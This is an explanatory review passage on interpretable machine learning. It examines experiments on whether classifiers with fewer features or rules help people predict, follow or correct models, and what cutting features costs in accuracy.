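Short lists can be stable. In large samples from the five-feature example, a search for the best small tree selects {A, B} every time, because neither feature has a substitute. If the data also contained a near-copy of A, the search might select A in some samples and the near-copy in others. A three-feature list of A, its near-copy and B would then be more stable than a two-feature list.

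## Whether people understand a classifier better with fewer features

The usual argument for a short list of features is that people find it easier to use. Testing this requires experiments in which researchers score what people do with a model. The most common measure is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output. Other experiments measure whether people follow a model when it is right and correct it when it is wrong, and which explanations they prefer.

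People may be able to predict a classifier's outputs without being able to spot its errors. In the five-feature example, a classifier that repeats lab test C is easy to predict, but a fifth of its outputs are wrong, and a doctor who sees only C can't tell which. A doctor who also sees A and B and knows the rule can correct them all.

### The same predictions, presented in four ways

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports the largest experiments on the number of features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants, laypeople from Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks), estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model.

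The researchers varied two things about the model. It used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000,

so an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet came to $840,000. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added coefficients for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. After rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two models gave the same prediction for every apartment but one. Any difference in behaviour on the other apartments therefore had to come from how the model looked, not from what it predicted.

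The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four groups and another 250 who had no model. After ten practice apartments, they were shown 12 new ones. For each, people with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual price.

Both models were regressions that predicted a price, so the results may not carry over fully to classifiers. Everyone also saw all eight values for each apartment, even the two-feature groups, who had fewer coefficients to consider. In practice, feature selection may also remove the dropped features from the user's screen, which these experiments did not test.

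### Predicting what the model will output

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting its output, in the first experiment and in a second one with 750 people and prices a tenth as high. People who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model were the worst, even compared with those who saw no coefficients.

A pilot for the third experiment suggests that people remember a simple rule. Before seeing the model's prediction for a new apartment, participants who had been using the visible two-feature model gave price estimates closer to that prediction than other participants did.

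Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the size of an explanation more finely. They wrote sets of if-then rules that supposedly described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants did three tasks:

- Simulation: use the rules to choose a suitable food or medicine.
- Verification: check whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
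- Counterfactual: decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

They recruited 900 people for six experiments but analysed the results of only 367. They excluded most of the others because they had failed the practice questions. The two experiments on size included 128 of the 367 and used sets of two, five or ten rules. Response time rose by about one second per extra rule, or eight or nine seconds from two rules to ten, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of the two settings after correction for multiple tests. People also rated longer sets as harder to use, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale between two rules and ten. The number of rules had no significant effect on how often people answered correctly.

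Lage and colleagues may have found no effect on accuracy because they told participants to put accuracy before speed and set no time limit, so any difficulty would show up mainly as extra time. In their pilot studies, time pressure greatly reduced accuracy. The results also apply only to people who had already shown they could follow the rules.

Other kinds of complexity mattered more than length. Each new concept, a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules, slowed people by about six seconds. Naming the concept and defining it separately shortened the rules but slowed people by a further 8 to 13 seconds. Using the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. If this holds for real classifiers, replacing several features with one newly defined variable could make an explanation shorter but slower to use.

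In the experiments on size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and their odds of answering correctly were only about a fifth to a quarter as high. Someone who can apply a short set of rules to a case may therefore still struggle to work out what would change the decision.

### Five features from a small model or a large one

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) ran an experiment on image classifiers that separates the size of the model from the amount people have to read. A deep network turns each picture into learned features (patterns such as a feathery texture), and its final layer computes a weighted sum of them for each class. They replaced this layer with one fitted by the elastic net, which reduced the features used per class from 2,048 to an average of 39 in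 the network used for the experiment. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, fell from about 61% to 58%.

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw five of the features that the classifier used to recognise one class, drawn as images and labelled with their weights. Without knowing the class, they chose which of three photographs the classifier would consider the best match. The experiment ran 1,000 trials with the original final layer and 1,000 with a sparse one, and five workers voted on the answer in each trial. The workers chose correctly in 63.0% of trials with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original, which is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

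The workers saw five features in both cases, so the amount they had to read does not explain the sparse layer's advantage. The sparse layer probably did better because five features represent much more of a classifier that uses 39 than of one that uses 2,048. Wong and colleagues found the same pattern without human participants, in a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When each version used only its five most heavily weighted features, the sparse version's accuracy stayed at 90%, while the original's fell from 92% to 53%, barely better than guessing.

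This is a reason to be cautious about explanations that list the top five features of a large classifier. Such a list may be as short as the full list for a five-feature classifier but describe much less of what its classifier does. But the evidence is indirect for ordinary datasets, because people had to interpret pictures of learned patterns rather than familiar variables such as age or weight.

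More recent work studies language models, where a longer explanation can be better. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) varied the number of text passages in an explanation from one to three. It concludes that more sentences can provide useful context for predicting a model's answers, and that whole sentences are more useful than isolated words.

Such tests sometimes use language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that studies with human participants are difficult to scale, but warns that language models can bypass the explanations. If a language model can guess the answer without the explanation, its success doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

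### Following the model's advice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the small, visible model more closely than the large, hidden one. They measured the gap between each person's final price estimate and the model's prediction. On typical apartments, this gap did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the three experiments that tested this.

On typical apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one but worse estimates than the model itself, so following the model more closely would have helped. In the first two experiments, people who saw eight coefficients strayed furthest from the model and made the largest errors, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

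In the first experiment, people with the visible two-feature model were more confident that their model's predictions were right than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed the predictions no more closely. In the second experiment, even the difference in confidence was not significant.

A small gap between a person's estimate and the model's prediction doesn't always mean that the person trusted the model, since they may have had the same price in mind already. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, therefore asked for estimates of all 12 prices before introducing the model, and then let people revise them. This makes it possible to calculate the weight of advice,

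|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Again, there was no significant difference between the small visible model and the large hidden one. Nor did it matter whether the hidden model's predictions carried the label "Model" or "Human Expert".

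The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show only that people who already had the model made no more use of it when it was small and visible. Simple models may still affect trust in other ways. A hospital may refuse to adopt a model it can't inspect, and the researchers point out that they did not study adoption.

### Correcting the model's errors

The last apartments in each experiment tested whether people would notice a serious mistake. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but the prediction was clearly much too high.

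People with any of the four versions of the model gave higher estimates than people without a model. Showing people the coefficients made them worse at correcting the model's mistaken prediction, as their estimates stayed closer to it. The table shows whether this happened in each experiment.

| Experiment | People | Main change in the design | Did visible coefficients reduce corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|
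| 1 | 1,250 | none | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated the price before seeing the model | no |
| 4 | 800 | some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | yes without the warning, not significantly with it |

The results were mixed for a less unusual apartment, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The models predicted $1.1 million and $1.2 million. In the first two experiments, showing people the coefficients did not significantly change how far they moved from the prediction, but people who saw them made larger errors about the actual price. People with no model did better than those with one.

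Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible coefficients did harm. The numbers on the screen may overload people with information and distract them from the apartment's odd layout. People may also anchor on a number they already have in mind, meaning that they stay close to it. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction, so those who could simulate the model well were looking at a price that was far too high. In the third experiment, they were looking at their own first estimate of the price instead.

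The fourth experiment left out the guessing step to remove this source of anchoring. It used only the two-feature model and added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants were told in red text that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. Participants who didn't see this message again corrected the model less on both apartments when its coefficients were visible. Those who saw the message corrected the model more, and showing the coefficients no longer had an effect for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, the effect was weaker and not statistically significant.

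This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The screen showed only two coefficients and a constant, which is not much to take in. Seeing how the price added up might also have made it look justified, and a warning about the bathrooms would help in that case too. The psychology is less well supported than the practical lessons, which are to warn people about unusual cases and to ask for their own judgement before showing them the model's.

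The number of features affected corrections less consistently than the visibility of the coefficients did. For the three-bathroom apartment, the effect was significant in the second and third experiments but not in the first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't interpret the later results. They concluded that the number of features had no strong effect, so they dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment.

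Transparency did help with a different task, finding the model's weakness in advance. The researchers noticed that the model added $350,000 to the price for every extra bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, and used this to design the invented apartments. They say this analysis would have been harder with a hidden model. The same coefficients that mislead a person pricing a series of apartments may therefore help a developer look for faults.

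Wong and colleagues provide more evidence that small models help developers. They examined a classifier of toxic comments that other researchers had trained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. The sparse final layer showed that the classifier now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse version's prediction to "not toxic" 74% of the time. Doing so had the same effect 62% of the time on the version with the original final layer, where the bias was harder to see.

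They also tested whether people could recognise what had caused an error. In more than 30% of the sparse image classifier's mistakes, switching off a single learned feature corrected the prediction. Workers who saw the photograph and a picture of that feature said the two matched in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. But the researchers had already picked out the mistakes, so this doesn't show that the workers would have noticed them. The researchers also made no comparison with the original layer.

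### Choosing features that people understand

A short explanation is of little use if the reader doesn't know what the features mean. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) therefore select features partly by how well people understand them. Laypeople rate each feature on the Feature Understandability Scale, which has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. They answer each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the feature's score is the average.

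Some of the statements are about understanding, such as whether the rater knows what the feature measures, understands its units and can tell a high value from a low one. Others are about whether the feature is important for the outcome, should be used to predict it and is fair to use. The score therefore combines understanding with approval, and a useful feature can lose points because people don't expect it to matter.

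In the pilot study, published in April 2026, Rossberg and colleagues used ratings from 54 people and two public datasets. One dataset records which customers left a phone company, and the other contains medical measurements for predicting whether someone smokes. They took the ten most informative features in each dataset and kept the five that people understood best. This changed balanced accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points compared with using the five most informative features. They did not test the resulting explanations on people.

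Hearing in the left ear got one of the lowest scores in the medical data, although it seems easy to understand. The researchers suspect that the measurement scale confused people. If so, a clearer label might work better than dropping the feature.

*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, October 2026) collected about 30 ratings per feature and tested the explanations. The researchers ranked the features by RFE with a random forest. For the comparison explanations, they kept the top five features. For the others, they cut the ranking where the importance scores levelled off, which left nine features in the phone data and eight in the medical data, and then kept the five with the highest understandability scores.

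They chose five features to keep the explanations short and easy to read while still providing enough information. The table shows the selected features.

| Dataset | Most informative | Informative and understandable |
|---|---|---|
| Phone customers | length of time as a customer, online backup, online security, technical support, contract | internet service, technical support, total charges, monthly charges, contract |
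| Smoking | GTP (a liver enzyme), serum creatinine, height, gender, haemoglobin | height, age, gender, haemoglobin, weight |

The understandability scores rose by only 0.20 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale. The gains were small partly because the two selections shared two features in the phone data and three in the medical data, and partly because people gave most features similar scores.

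### Which explanations people prefer

For each selection, Rossberg and colleagues trained a random forest and used SHAP to find which features counted for or against a prediction. A template turned the result into a sentence or two. One explanation listed a month-to-month contract, a fibre-optic connection, no technical support and above-average monthly charges as reasons a customer would leave, and below-average total charges as evidence against that prediction.

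Sixty people compared pairs of explanations for the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with more understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons (62%) for the phone data and 200 of 300 (67%) for the medical data. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants, the estimated probability that a typical person would prefer this version is 64.5% for the phone data and about 72% for the medical data. Both results are significantly above 50%.

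Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a ten-item quality scale with scores from 10 to 50. The explanations with more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher in the phone data and 0.08 points higher in the medical data, but neither difference was significant. In the phone data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 points lower to 2.51 points higher, so a modest improvement is possible.

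Direct comparisons are often more sensitive than separate ratings because people can see what differs. Participants also varied widely in how generously they rated, and nobody had validated the quality scale. Still, it is odd that the medical data produced the stronger preference but almost no difference in ratings. People may be able to say which of two explanations uses more familiar words without finding either much better as an explanation.

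Participants reported which explanation they understood better, but the study did not test their understanding by asking them to predict the classifier's output, spot an error or answer a question about the case. The explanations would be little help with such tasks because they list which features count for and against a prediction but not how much each one counts. A reader of the phone example could not tell whether a customer with the same contract but lower monthly charges would also leave.

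Both groups of explanations used five features, so the experiment shows that people care which features an explanation contains, but not whether they would prefer five features to three or ten.

### What five features cost in accuracy

Rossberg and colleagues conclude that using more understandable features barely lowers accuracy. That is true when comparing the two sets of five features. But they also trained random forests on all the features, 19 in the phone data and 24 in the medical data, and those results show how much keeping only five lowered accuracy.

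| Measure | All features | Five most informative | Five informative and understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone data, balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| Medical data, balanced accuracy | 83.1% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Medical data, smokers identified | 86.9% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| Medical data, non-smokers wrongly labelled as smokers | 21% | 45% | 44% |

The last row follows from the two above it. In the medical data, both five-feature forests identify more of the smokers than the forest with all 24 features, but they also mislabel more than twice as many non-smokers. Cutting the 24 features to five lowered balanced accuracy by between seven and eight percentage points, while swapping the liver enzyme and creatinine for age and weight made almost no difference to it.

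The comparison is inexact because Rossberg and colleagues tuned the settings of the five-feature forests and tested them on a single split of the data. They kept the default settings for the forests with all the features, except for balancing the classes, and averaged the results over 50 splits. The choice of split is unlikely to explain the gap in the medical data, because balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across the 50 splits. Tuning usually improves accuracy, so a tuned forest with all 24 features might have widened the gap.

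In the phone data, the five-feature forests did about two points better than the forest with all the features. Tuning may account for some or all of the difference, so the result is weak evidence that dropping features improved the predictions.

Five features may also be fewer than people need. In a study by Lage and colleagues, participants were not measurably less accurate with ten rules than with two, though they took eight or nine seconds longer. Rules are not the same as features, but the result suggests testing longer explanations before giving up a classifier's accuracy for brevity. The eight medical features that Rossberg and colleagues had before their final cut would be a good set to test first.
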